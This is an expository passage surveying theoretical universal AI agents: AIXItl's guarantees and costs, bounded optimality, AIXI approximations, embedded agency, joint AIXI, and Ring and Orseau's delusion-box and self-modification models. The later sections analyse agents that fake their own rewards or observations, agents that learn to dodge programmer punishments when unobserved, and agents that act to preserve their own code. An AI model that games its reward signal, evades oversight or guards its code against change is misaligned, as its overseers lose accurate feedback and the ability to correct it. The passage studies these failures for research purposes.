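No program can compute $V^p_\xi$ exactly, but a program can compute a useful lower bound and claim that. Suppose it finds a 10-bit environment program that fits the history, and calculates that its own plan would earn a total reward of 5 there. That environment alone contributes $5 \times 2^{-10}$ to the value. If rewards are never negative, the other environments can only add to this, so the program can claim $5/1024$ without overstating the value. With more time it can find more environments and raise its claim.

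### The guarantee and its price

Hutter's theorem is that, after every history, AIXItl acts on a claim at least as high as that of any program that has at most $l$ bits, runs within time $t$ per step and has a proof of VA at most $n$ bits long. This follows immediately because AIXItl picks the highest claim from a set of programs that includes every such program. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, another of Hutter's papers, states the result more boldly, calling the agent superior to any other with the same time and space limits.

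The bolder version is misleading because the theorem is about claimed values, and a higher claim need not bring more reward. Suppose the proof search has accepted only two programs, A and B. A has a two-step plan worth 0.9. It claims 0.9 at the first step and 0 at the second, which VA allows because 0 is not an overestimate. B always claims 0.1, its true value after any history. AIXItl takes A's first action, then switches to B and ends up with a value of 0.1, although following A throughout would have been worth 0.9. Hutter acknowledged a related difficulty, that one program may be bad at continuing what another has begun, much as a chess player may struggle to take over someone else's game.

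The values also depend on the universal mixture, which depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike notes that AIXItl therefore inherits AIXI's problem with dogmatic priors.

Nor does AIXItl keep to the limits that it sets for its rivals. There are $2^l$ strings of exactly $l$ bits, and about twice as many if one includes the shorter ones. In the worst case AIXItl runs them all for time $t$, so each step takes time of order

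$$t \cdot 2^{l}$$

With $l = 1000$, which is 125 bytes of code, this is about $10^{301}$ program runs for a single action. A computer running $10^{18}$ programs per second would need about $10^{283}$ seconds, while the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. With one second per action, the same computer could handle programs of about 60 bits.

The proof search takes even longer, though it happens only once. Checking all the strings takes time of order $n^2 \cdot 2^n$, and $n$ is normally much larger than $l$, since a proof about a program has to contain the program. With $n = 10{,}000$ this is about $10^{3018}$ operations. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* compares the method to a person who thinks of several responses, estimates their consequences and picks the best. It concedes that blind search is inferior to human thinking, but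 "only" in computation time, which is a serious weakness in an agent meant to respect a time limit.

### What the proof requirement excludes

AIXItl can ignore a good program for several reasons. The program may act well but be unable to compute a high claim in time, so AIXItl selects a worse program that can justify a higher one. Its claims may be valid, but the shortest proof of this may be longer than $n$ bits, or there may be no proof at all. Hutter doubted that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a program could produce good actions without some way of justifying them, but he accepted that this justification might not yield a usable bound on the program's value.

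Leike constructs a universal machine on which the requirement excludes every program, so AIXItl never accepts one, whatever the values of $t$, $l$ and $n$. The construction uses a program $q$ that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers, and halts if it finds a contradiction. At step $k$ the machine first runs $q$ for $k$ steps. If $q$ has halted, the machine outputs a claimed value of 2, although no value can exceed 1. Otherwise it runs the agent's program as usual.

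If Peano arithmetic is consistent, $q$ never halts, and the machine behaves exactly like an ordinary one. But a proof of VA$(p)$ for any program $p$ would also show that $q$ never halts, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the set of accepted programs stays empty.

With a stronger formal system that proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic, AIXItl could accept programs on this machine, but the same construction gives another machine that causes the same problem for the stronger system. Like the dogmatic prior, the example is contrived, but it shows that AIXItl's behaviour can depend on the formal system as well as on the universal machine.

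Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated. An agent within $\varepsilon$ of AIXI's value is limit computable, so one can run the algorithm that approximates it and stop when time runs out. This simpler agent approaches AIXI as its time increases, which AIXItl does not always do, as the machine above shows. But the simpler agent's output does not show how close it is to AIXI at any moment, whereas AIXItl's claims are at least proven lower bounds.

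### Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

AIXItl asks at every step which program to trust, and most of its cost comes from asking. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, had already proposed a different standard in 1995, before AIXI existed. They choose the program once, before the agent starts, and judge it by how well it does when it runs on a particular machine in real time. For a machine $M$ that can run the set of programs $\mathcal{L}_M$, and a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with probabilities $P(E)$, the bounded-optimal program is

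$$p_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} P(E)\; U(p, M, E)$$

where $U(p, M, E)$ is the utility of the history that results when $M$ runs $p$ in $E$. The time that $p$ spends thinking affects its score because the environment keeps changing in the meantime.

Russell and Subramanian optimise the agent's program, because that is the only thing designers control directly. They reject the more familiar standard of choosing the best action because often no program can meet it. A chess program that searches every line to the end would eventually find the right move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on the clock. Requiring the agent to choose the best use of its thinking time before each move doesn't solve this problem, because that choice also takes time and can be harder than choosing the move. A machine can always meet Russell and Subramanian's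 standard, because it can run only finitely many programs and at least one of them must have the best score.

They work out a small class of cases in full. An agent has a few decision rules, each with a running time and an expected quality, and when a deadline arrives at an unpredictable moment, it must act on the best answer it has so far. In their example the rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within 10 seconds. The 7-second rule has the highest quality, but alone it scores only $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, because it finishes before the deadline just 30 per cent of the time. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule scores $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and no other sequence does better.

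Russell and Subramanian applied the method to a model of a machine that sorts letters by postcode, where the next letter may arrive before a neural network has read the last one. At about six letters per minute, the best sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7 per cent with no extra computing power.

They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, given a machine faster by some constant factor, it does as well as any other program once the problems are complex enough. This allows a program to be built without knowing the deadline. The program runs a solution designed for a deadline of 1 second, then one for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it has always finished a solution designed for at least the time that has passed. After 10 seconds, for example, the faster machine has done 40 seconds'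 worth of work, enough to finish the solutions for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds (31 in total).

### A bounded agent that rewrites itself

Russell and Subramanian end by remarking that if a learning agent's program is too small to hold everything the agent will need, there may be no single best configuration for its whole life. The agent will then have to rewrite itself as its program becomes obsolete.

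Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), turn this idea into an equation by combining bounded optimality with the Legg-Hutter measure. Let $\Pi^{t,l}$ be the set of programs that run for at most $t$ computation steps per interaction and fit, together with their working memory, into $l$ bits. At each step the current program $\pi_k$ outputs both an action $a_k$ and its successor $\pi_{k+1}$, which must also belong to $\Pi^{t,l}$. The optimal agent is

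$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{t,l}} V(\pi_1, \epsilon)$$

$$V(\pi_k, h_{<k}) = \sum_{a_k,\,\pi_{k+1}} \pi_k(a_k, \pi_{k+1} \mid o_{k-1}) \sum_{o_k} \rho(o_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)\Big[\gamma_k\, u(h_{1:k}) + V(\pi_{k+1}, h_{1:k})\Big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the empty history, $u$ is a utility function, $\gamma_k$ is the discount weight and $\rho$ is a universal mixture, which can include whatever the designer knows about the world. The last term contains $\pi_{k+1}$ where an ordinary value equation would repeat the same policy.

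The program receives only the latest observation $o_{k-1}$, so it can remember something only by writing it into its successor. Learning and self-modification are therefore the same operation in this model. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits, 600 of which contain code for identifying which of two worlds it is in. Once it has done so, it can write a successor that uses those 600 bits for planning instead.

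The agent also needs no rule for deciding whether a successor is good enough, because the maximisation over $\pi_1$ already accounts for every successor that each possible first program would write, and every successor of those. A Gödel machine must make that judgement while it runs, since it rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Orseau and Ring's optimal agent may rewrite itself without justification, because its designer has chosen a first program whose rewrites turn out well on average.

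This moves the whole difficulty to the designer. Orseau and Ring note that their definition is uncomputable, although the agent it defines is a program of limited size and so can run on a computer. To find that program, the designer would have to compare the values of finitely many programs in a universal mixture, and no algorithm can compute those values. A simpler, computable mixture would remove that obstacle but would still leave about $2^l$ programs to compare over their whole lifetimes. For chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian do not identify the best one, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for all but simple agents.

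AIXItl searches for a good program itself, so its running time includes the search. Bounded optimality does not count the computation used in this search, which is reasonable if a designer can prove something about a narrow class of programs, as with the letter sorter. It is less helpful for a general agent, because the designer's computing power is also limited.

### Approximations of AIXI

Practical work has mostly dropped AIXItl's proofs and approximated AIXI's two parts, prediction and planning, separately. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009, final version 2011), Veness, Ng and colleagues built the first approximation that could run on an ordinary computer, an agent usually called MC-AIXI-CTW.

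For prediction, the agent replaces the universal mixture with a mixture of prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, at most 96 in the experiments. The prior favours smaller trees, and context tree weighting (CTW) computes the mixture exactly and quickly. For planning, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

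The nine test domains were two small mazes, a 4 × 4 grid, two versions of a puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors, noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a three-card form of poker and a version of Pacman with restricted vision. The agent started without the rules and came close to optimal play in all except Pacman, where nobody knows the optimum. The simplest maze took 5,000 steps of experience and 0.1 seconds of search per action. Noughts and crosses took 500,000 steps and 4.1 seconds, and the poker game took 5 million steps. In Pacman, which has about $10^{60}$ states, the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

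Hutter wrote in 2012 that this work had finally muted the criticism that the theory was only a theory. The results are real but modest, and the agent lost much of what makes AIXI general. If a reward depends on something that happened 100 bits ago and has left no trace since, a tree of depth 96 cannot represent the connection. The agent also planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few for much exploration to increase its reward within the plan, so Veness and colleagues made it take random actions while it learned.

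Later work approximates the universal mixture itself. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes neural networks trained to predict the output of random programs run on universal machines. The best possible predictor for this data is a form of Solomonoff induction, so a good enough network should come close to it. The results suggest that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data. The search, which takes a lot of computation, then happens during training, before the agent has to act. The limitation that Li and Teng proved for predictors that are close to the ideal only on average still applies.

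Another approach changes the prior. A speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, gives less weight to hypotheses that take a long time to compute. This makes the mixture computable, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues report in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that such versions of AIXI are still impractical.

Their paper also assesses how far the theory guides practice. Its authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, who developed much of the theory. The paper compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which is not enough by itself to build a modern engine, and says that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Brute-force approximations improve with more computation, but steady gains require very rapidly growing amounts of it.

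Genewein and colleagues nevertheless see a connection with large language models. Training a network to predict internet text also trains it to compress that text, and they interpret this as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression. Following AIXI's formula would then mean adding explicit search and planning to the predictor. They leave open how closely current agent software matches this description, and whether models trained further with rewards learn to plan implicitly. They say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. The interpretation also came after the technology it describes, so the success of language models is weak evidence for the theory.

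## AIXI placed inside its own world: the embodied AIXItl and joint AIXI

AIXI's environment programs can simulate anything outside its input and output channels, even a robot that looks exactly like the one AIXI controls, but the actions they read always come from AIXI's formula. None of its hypotheses therefore describes a change in the computation that produces those actions. In a physical agent, overheating, a power cut or tampering with its hardware can change how it chooses.

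Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difference between dualistic and embedded agents with two characters. Alexei, a video-game player, can hold every game he might be playing in his head and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Because she consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her, she can study and improve herself, but the world can also break her. For Demski and Garrabrant, AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, and nobody has a comparable theory of agents like Emmy. They divide what is missing into four subproblems:

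- Decision theory: how to compare actions when the agent's choice is itself a fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models: how to reason with models that fit inside an agent much smaller than its world, so that the true world is not among its hypotheses.
- Robust delegation: how to build a more intelligent successor that still serves the original goals. This includes Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting an agent much smarter than oneself.
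- Subsystem alignment: how to keep the agent's own parts, such as a powerful internal search, from working against it.

The first subproblem appears even in a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. An agent that knows its own program may be certain that it will take the ten. To evaluate taking the five, it must condition on an event of probability zero, and the formula for conditional probability gives 0/0. An agent that searches for proofs about its actions can even take the five because it has proved "if I take the ten, I get nothing". Since the agent doesn't take the ten, the statement is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. AIXI avoids this problem only because its hypotheses don't predict its own actions.

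### A game that rewards rewriting one's own program

In 2014 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the complaint about AIXI into a concrete game. It takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots carry goods and each robot's program is stored in memory registers that are part of the simulation. The game has two cells and lasts five steps. The player's robot starts in the left cell, its home, with goods worth \$1. A second robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with goods worth \$100. The player's score is the value of the goods that robots in the left cell hold at the end.

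Omega will put down its \$100 at step three in return for the other robot's \$1, but only if it is sure that the robot will put down the \$1 too. Omega cannot simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it inspects the robot's first eight registers, which must contain a particular short program that drops the \$1 and does nothing else that turn. A winning robot moves right, rewrites its registers, drops the \$1, picks up the \$100 and goes home, one action per step. Soares wrote a small fixed program that does this.

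Suppose AIXItl is installed in the robot, with percepts arriving in the input register and actions leaving through the output register, and plays the game as often as it needs to learn the rules. It can work out what Omega wants, and its search may even simulate the small program that wins. But AIXItl only copies the simulated program's actions, and no action it outputs replaces the contents of its own registers. The robot can move right and drop its goods at the proper moment, but the registers still contain AIXItl, so Omega keeps the \$100. More training or a larger AIXItl makes no difference, and an uncomputable AIXI would fail in the same way.

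One could call the game unfair, since for any agent there is some game that punishes it. Soares replied that this game does not single out AIXItl, because Omega trades with any robot that adopts the required code, and an intelligent agent with access to its own registers should be able to learn to do so.

An opponent that reads source code is odd, so Soares added a game in which Omega detects the agent's heat instead. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. The agent can instead exploit Omega for 3, but finding out how takes a long computation that heats its processor. Omega defects whenever it detects the heat, and then each gets 1. AIXItl runs a huge number of programs at every step, whatever it ends up doing, so it always produces the heat and gets 1, while a trivial program that always cooperates gets 2. Hutter's stronger claim, that AIXItl is superior to any other agent with the same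 limits, is false in both games because it depends on the assumption that an agent affects the world only through its chosen actions.

### Repairs and objections

The obvious repair is to connect AIXItl's output to its program registers. Soares answered that the robot may no longer be running AIXItl after the first rewrite, so nothing proved about AIXItl applies to it, and one cannot even be sure that the new program still models its environment. The first rewrite would also probably be fatal, since AIXItl starts with no idea which rewrites are harmful. Defenders of AIXItl objected, correctly, that every agent that starts in ignorance has this problem, as the heaven-and-hell example also shows. Soares's small program wins because its designer already knew the rules. Even so, none of the theory that made AIXItl attractive applies to the repaired agent.

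A more careful proposal runs AIXItl as a protected layer whose "action" is a whole program. The machine stores a backup of AIXItl, hands control to the new program and restores AIXItl when that program ends. If every program in the chosen language halts and none can alter the backup, no rewrite can permanently replace AIXItl. With this change, AIXItl could win Soares's main game, because Omega checks only eight registers and the backup can be stored in another one.

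The layer works by separating the agent from the world again, since the backup must be stored where nothing in the world can reach it. In an earlier version of the game, the other robot rewarded a visitor only if the visitor's code was the smallest program that never acts, and a stored backup would presumably violate that condition. Because the machine always restores AIXItl, the layer also rules out a permanent handover to a better learner, which is the most useful self-modification for an agent with limited computing power.

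The most persistent objection was that Solomonoff induction could learn that the agent's body matters. Some of AIXI's hypotheses simulate a room containing a robot whose camera supplies the percepts and whose motors carry out the actions. A falling anvil would crush the simulated camera and motors, so AIXI can predict that its percepts will go blank and its actions will stop having effects. In other hypotheses, a different program's output replaces AIXI's in controlling the actions from some moment on, which is how a rewrite of AIXI's code would look from outside.

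These hypotheses cover the consequences of damage but omit the link between the processor and the motors. The simulated camera feeds a simulated processor, but the motor commands come from AIXI's formula. If a laser cut the processor in half, the motors would still receive the best possible commands. A hypothesis can include the effect of processor damage on the commands, but only through a separate rule that such damage garbles them, because the simulated processor doesn't produce them.

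The dispute is then mostly about how much weight such hypotheses get. In Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, the critic argues that they get too little. Suppose two programs agree on everything until the anvil falls, after which one continues as before and the other adds a special ending. The first program is shorter, so it gets more weight, and AIXI cannot test it and survive.

This argument applies to the processor but not to the camera. A blank image after the crash follows from the physics the program already simulates, so only a picture that continued would need a special rule. For the processor, the program does need an extra rule. If that rule takes 20 bits to state, its prior odds are about one in a million, so AIXI would need evidence for it before the accident.

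Programmers could try to supply the evidence. One suggestion in the dialogue is to lower the reward whenever the robot lifts an anvil. AIXI would then learn to predict the programmers instead of the danger. It would ignore any hazard they had overlooked, and it would have reason to find out whether the punishments stop when nobody is near the button. A better suggestion is to interfere with the hardware in small, reversible ways, such as by slowing one arm with a magnet.

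AIXI learns little from such experiments if the interference changes the recorded actions, because it takes past actions as given and draws no conclusions from them. A variant of AIXI could instead recompute what it would have chosen at each past step and compare this with what its camera showed its body doing. Any mismatch would then be part of the percepts it has to explain, and would give it evidence for the hypothesis that tampering with the box garbles its commands. This variant would plausibly protect its processor, but it is unclear whether it would value a faster one, since it still would not treat the processor as the source of its choices.

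### Joint AIXI

A more direct way to put AIXI in its world is to let its hypotheses generate the actions too. Critics had usually assumed that this would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before Wyeth and Hutter did so in their paper on embeddedness failures. Their agent, joint AIXI, treats the whole history of actions and percepts as one sequence and predicts it with Solomonoff's universal mixture $\xi_U$. Each hypothesis $\nu_i$, with prior weight $w_i$, now assigns probabilities to actions as well as percepts. The prediction for the next percept is

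$$\xi_U(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_i w_i(h_{<t}a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t), \qquad w_i(h_{<t}a_t) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}$$

and joint AIXI chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under these predictions.

AIXI changes the weights of its hypotheses only in response to percepts, whereas joint AIXI also gives more weight to a hypothesis that predicted the agent's action. Suppose the reward is always 1 under hypothesis A and always 0 under hypothesis B, and that A predicts Left with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. If the two start with equal weight, AIXI values both actions at 0.5. Joint AIXI values Left at 0.9 and Right at 0.1, although the action has no effect on the reward. It treats its own action as evidence about which world it is in, as evidential decision theory recommends.

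This effect depends on a link between the agent and its surroundings. If every hypothesis paired a policy with an environment, and their weights were independent, the policies would cancel out and joint AIXI would make essentially the same predictions as AIXI. Joint AIXI also includes programs that produce both actions and percepts by a single rule, as the laws of physics do for a robot and the room around it.

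Joint AIXI is still only partly embedded. Like AIXI, it plans by taking a maximum over every future action, so it uses its predictions about its own actions to weigh hypotheses but never to forecast what it will do. It can consider a world in which a blow to the processor makes the robot behave erratically, yet it plans as if it will still choose well afterwards.

Joint AIXI's hypotheses also lack a grain of truth. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that, to meet this condition, an agent that predicts itself must have a hypothesis class containing the true process that generates the agent and the environment together. Joint AIXI's actions come from a maximisation that is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the usual convergence theorems do not apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary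 picks the actions, and ask whether the agent still learns to predict the percepts.

### An environment that copies the action

The simplest test is an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, that returns each action as the percept. A history might begin 00 11 11 00, where the second bit of each pair repeats the first. AIXI learns this quickly because one of its hypotheses is a short copying program that fits whatever actions the agent takes. But Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequence of actions, the product of the probabilities that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the correct percepts goes to zero. The mixture's probability for the next copy is below one by at least some fixed amount infinitely often.

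This result comes from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), where the cause is the missing probability of semimeasures. The proof builds a string after which the mixture assigns almost no probability to either next bit. It fixes a number $n$, starts with the empty string and runs a program that approximates the mixture from below. Whenever the approximation gives the string extended by one bit a probability above $2^{-n}$, the proof adds the other bit instead. Each addition excludes more than $2^{-n}$ of a total probability that is at most one, so the procedure must stop.

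When it stops, the two possible continuations together have probability at most $2 \cdot 2^{-n}$. The string itself has far more, at least of order $1/n^2$, because a short program that contains $n$ can produce it by running the same procedure. For $n = 20$, the mixture's probability that another bit follows the string is at most about 0.0008, up to a constant factor. Nearly all the weight belongs to programs that print the string and then nothing more. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings and double every bit. In the resulting sequence, a substantial share of the weight repeatedly goes to programs that print an action but never its copy.

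This is milder than a failure to learn the copying rule. The mixture keeps giving weight to the possibility that no percept will come, but it doesn't come to predict the wrong percept. The probability of the correct copy always stays above some fixed positive number. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, add that the result depends on how one defines the universal mixture, and they think it holds for some versions but not all.

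### Normalisation and what it costs

One can remove the missing probability by dividing by the total for all possible next symbols:

$$\hat{\xi}_U(x \mid h) = \frac{\xi_U(x \mid h)}{\sum_{x'} \xi_U(x' \mid h)}$$

Lattimore and colleagues proved that this normalised predictor eventually learns any computable rule that fixes some of the bits, however arbitrary the other bits are. Wyeth and Hutter apply the theorem to agents to show that, in any deterministic environment in AIXI's class where the interaction never ends, the normalised probability of the correct percept tends to one, whatever actions the agent takes.

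The proof relies on the fact that a program needs extra bits to halt at a particular place. For example, a program that prints zeros for ever has a fixed length, but one that prints exactly $n$ zeros and halts must contain $n$. In general, the weight of the halting programs becomes negligible along every infinite sequence. So does the weight of the programs that print the history so far and then break the rule, because each can be converted into one that prints exactly that history and halts, using the first violation to mark where to stop. Lattimore and colleagues took the result about halting programs from an unpublished proof of 2010. Bauwens and Kuznetsov, who could not find a public version, proved convergence by a different method that also gives rates.

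Having to predict its own actions can increase a predictor's total error. In the copying environment, the normalised joint predictor's total error can be infinite, with the sum over the first $N$ steps at least of order $\log N/\log\log N$ for infinitely many $N$. AIXI's mixture, which takes the actions as given, has a total error of at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant, where $k$ is the length in bits of a program for the copying rule. On some action sequences, the normalised joint predictor becomes almost certain that the next percept will be a copy, yet the product of its probabilities for all later copies is zero.

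The positive theorem also doesn't cover environments with randomness. Lattimore and colleagues posed that case as an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter thought a positive answer was unlikely. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proved that a different predictor, whose hypotheses may use a reflective oracle, learns both deterministic and random rules.

Kusum compares the predictor with a hybrid hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and repeats the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. Programs with access to the oracle can compute those forecasts, so the hybrid is among the predictor's hypotheses, and the predictor can do worse than the hybrid by at most a bounded amount. This argument does not work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because its forecasts are harder to compute than its hypotheses, and Kusum's result leaves that case open.

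### When joint AIXI chooses its own actions

The theorems leave open how joint AIXI would behave in practice. An adversary constructed the sequences on which it fails to converge, and joint AIXI might never produce one. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that no computable random process has a positive chance of producing a sequence on which the predictor gives zero probability to the rule holding forever. This result does not apply to joint AIXI's actions, because they do not come from a computable process.

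The positive theorem covers joint AIXI's own actions, since it covers all action sequences, but it applies only to the normalised version of the agent and only to the percepts that follow the actions taken. To choose well, the agent must also predict what would have followed other actions.

Here joint AIXI may be worse off than AIXI. Suppose it has gone left for a long time, so that nearly all the weight belongs to hypotheses that predicted this. When it considers Right, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to Right. Hypotheses that gave Left probability 1 drop out, so the value of Right depends on hypotheses that predicted the agent's behaviour less well. This is a milder form of the five-dollar bill problem, because the universal mixture gives every action a positive probability and the agent never divides by zero.

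Nobody has shown whether this makes joint AIXI act badly, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. They would like a proof that its predictions converge quickly, on its own actions, in every environment AIXI considers. Two other designs, reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI, avoid the difficulty by including the agent's own policy among the possibilities it considers. For agents outside their world, Wyeth and Hutter think the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs rather than predict them.

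## The delusion box and mortal agents: when inputs and code can be changed

The agents described so far cannot tamper with the channel that delivers their percepts. A real robot can hold a photograph in front of its camera or rewire its reward circuit. Other things in the world can also alter its program and memory, since these are physical objects. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied these possibilities in two papers from 2011 and a third from 2012. Each paper relaxes some of AIXI's assumptions but keeps its unlimited computing power.

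### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model tampering with inputs as a device between the world and the agent's senses. An inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the delusion box applies a function $d_t$ to it before the agent receives it:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The agent chooses $d_t$ as part of its action. At the start $d_t$ leaves observations unchanged, and the question is which agents would keep it that way. Ring and Orseau compare four, which differ only in their utility function $u$ and in how they weight future steps:

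- The reward-seeking agent's utility is its latest reward, a number between 0 and 1, and it weights the next $m$ steps equally. AIXI is an agent of this kind.
- The goal-seeking agent has utility 1 at the step when its observations satisfy a goal, which can happen only once, and 0 at all other steps. Each step of delay halves the value of success.
- The prediction-seeking agent has utility 1 whenever it has correctly predicted its latest observation and 0 otherwise, with the same weights as the reward-seeker.
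- The knowledge-seeking agent has utility $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments consistent with the history $h$. Its utility rises as its observations rule out more environments, and it counts only the utility $m$ steps ahead.

The reward-seeker can program the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step, but it may not be sure that there is a box. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to there being one, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects in that case if it leaves the box alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$ per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds without a box. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if worlds without a box always give the full reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

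$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If the average honest reward is 0.5, the agent will use the box once it assigns a probability above about 0.67 to the box existing. If the average is 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91. For any average below 1, an agent that is sure enough the box exists will use it. It may well start at a lower probability, because the derivation makes the most pessimistic assumption about trying the box and the most optimistic one about leaving it alone. If worlds without a box also give an average reward of $\bar r$, a probability above $\bar r$ is enough.

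The goal-seeker can need far less evidence. Suppose the box would take 3 steps to display observations that satisfy the goal, while achieving the goal honestly would take 10. Faking success is then worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-3}$ and honest success is worth $2^{-10}$, so the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$ (less than 1 per cent).

The prediction-seeking agent does best in a predictable world, and the delusion box can supply one. Together, the environments that contain a box have more prior weight than the true environment alone. In line with Solomonoff's error bound, the agent therefore makes fewer errors learning that there is a box than learning everything else about its world. It then programs the box to show it something simple forever.

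Only the knowledge-seeker has no lasting reason to use the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) records Orseau's tentative view that the knowledge-seeker's utility function may be the only non-trivial one that an agent cannot satisfy by faking its inputs. Orseau also acknowledged that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. At the time of the interview, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter were finishing a paper on a version without this defect.

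Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and keep the words "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. The calculation of the reward-seeker's threshold is valid, but it assumes that the agent has explored enough to raise $P$ that high. The claim about the knowledge-seeker applies to a variant that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agents to converge to such variants, but this is doubtful in general, because Orseau had shown a year earlier that AIXI can stop exploring. A reward-seeker that stops exploring too early may never discover the box.

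Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker's behaviour with human drug use, except that the reward-seeker still sees the world and can reason as well as before, because it can fake its reward and let the rest of its observation through. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to overwrite their observations, which blinds them.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best choice for a general artificial intelligence. It behaves as intended, but nothing in its definition makes it do anything else its designers want. The arguments also don't cover every kind of utility function, because in all four agents $u$ depends on what the agent observes. A utility function may also take the agent's actions into account, and so give no credit for a reward that the agent produced by programming the box. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* proposes another remedy,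 in which the agent learns a model of its own calculations of future value.

### When the world can read the agent's code, or rewrite it

The companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), lets the agent modify its own code, which the environment can read but not change. What happens to the agent can then depend on which program it is running, as in Soares's game with Omega. The paper uses this to set up the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment offers the agent a very high reward for replacing itself with a trivial program that can only repeat a default action.

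As AlexMennen notes in the LessWrong entry *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility maximiser accepts the offer if the reward is higher than anything else it could obtain. It does very badly if it was mistaken about the offer. Suppose the agent looks ten steps ahead and expects an honest reward of 0.6 per step. A genuine offer gives the simpleton 1 per step, and a false one gives it nothing. Refusing is worth 6 and accepting is worth 10 times the probability that the offer is genuine, so the agent accepts when that probability is above 0.6. If it is wrong, no intelligent program remains to correct the error. Ring and Orseau call such agents mortal, because they can lose the ability to pursue their utility function.

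*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* also lets the environment write the agent's code. The agent's program is now an object in the inner environment, though an infinitely fast computer outside that environment still runs it. At each step the program outputs a function for the delusion box, an ordinary action and a proposal for its own next version. The environment returns an observation and the code that will run next, which may differ from the code the agent proposed. To choose well, the agent has to predict what each possible successor would do.

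For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. This agent has some reason to explore, since understanding a danger helps it avoid that danger. But they argue that it will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, action 1 is safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step, after which the environment restores it. Deletion works like a low reward, so the same reasoning applies as for AIXI. Once the agent gives enough weight to this environment, it never tries action 0 again. If action 0 later became harmless, or became the only protection against some greater danger, the agent would not find out.

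Ring and Orseau show that, in a special case, the reward-seeker can turn into a survival agent. In this case, the environment can replace the agent's program only with a simpleton, which always does the same thing and sets the delusion box to give a reward of 0. The agent can also fake its reward without losing any information about the world. An optimal reward-seeker then keeps the box set to 1, so its reward is 1 while its original program is running and 0 after it is replaced. This matches the survival agent's utility function. The two agents also weight the future in the same way, so they behave identically, whatever task the reward was meant to encourage.

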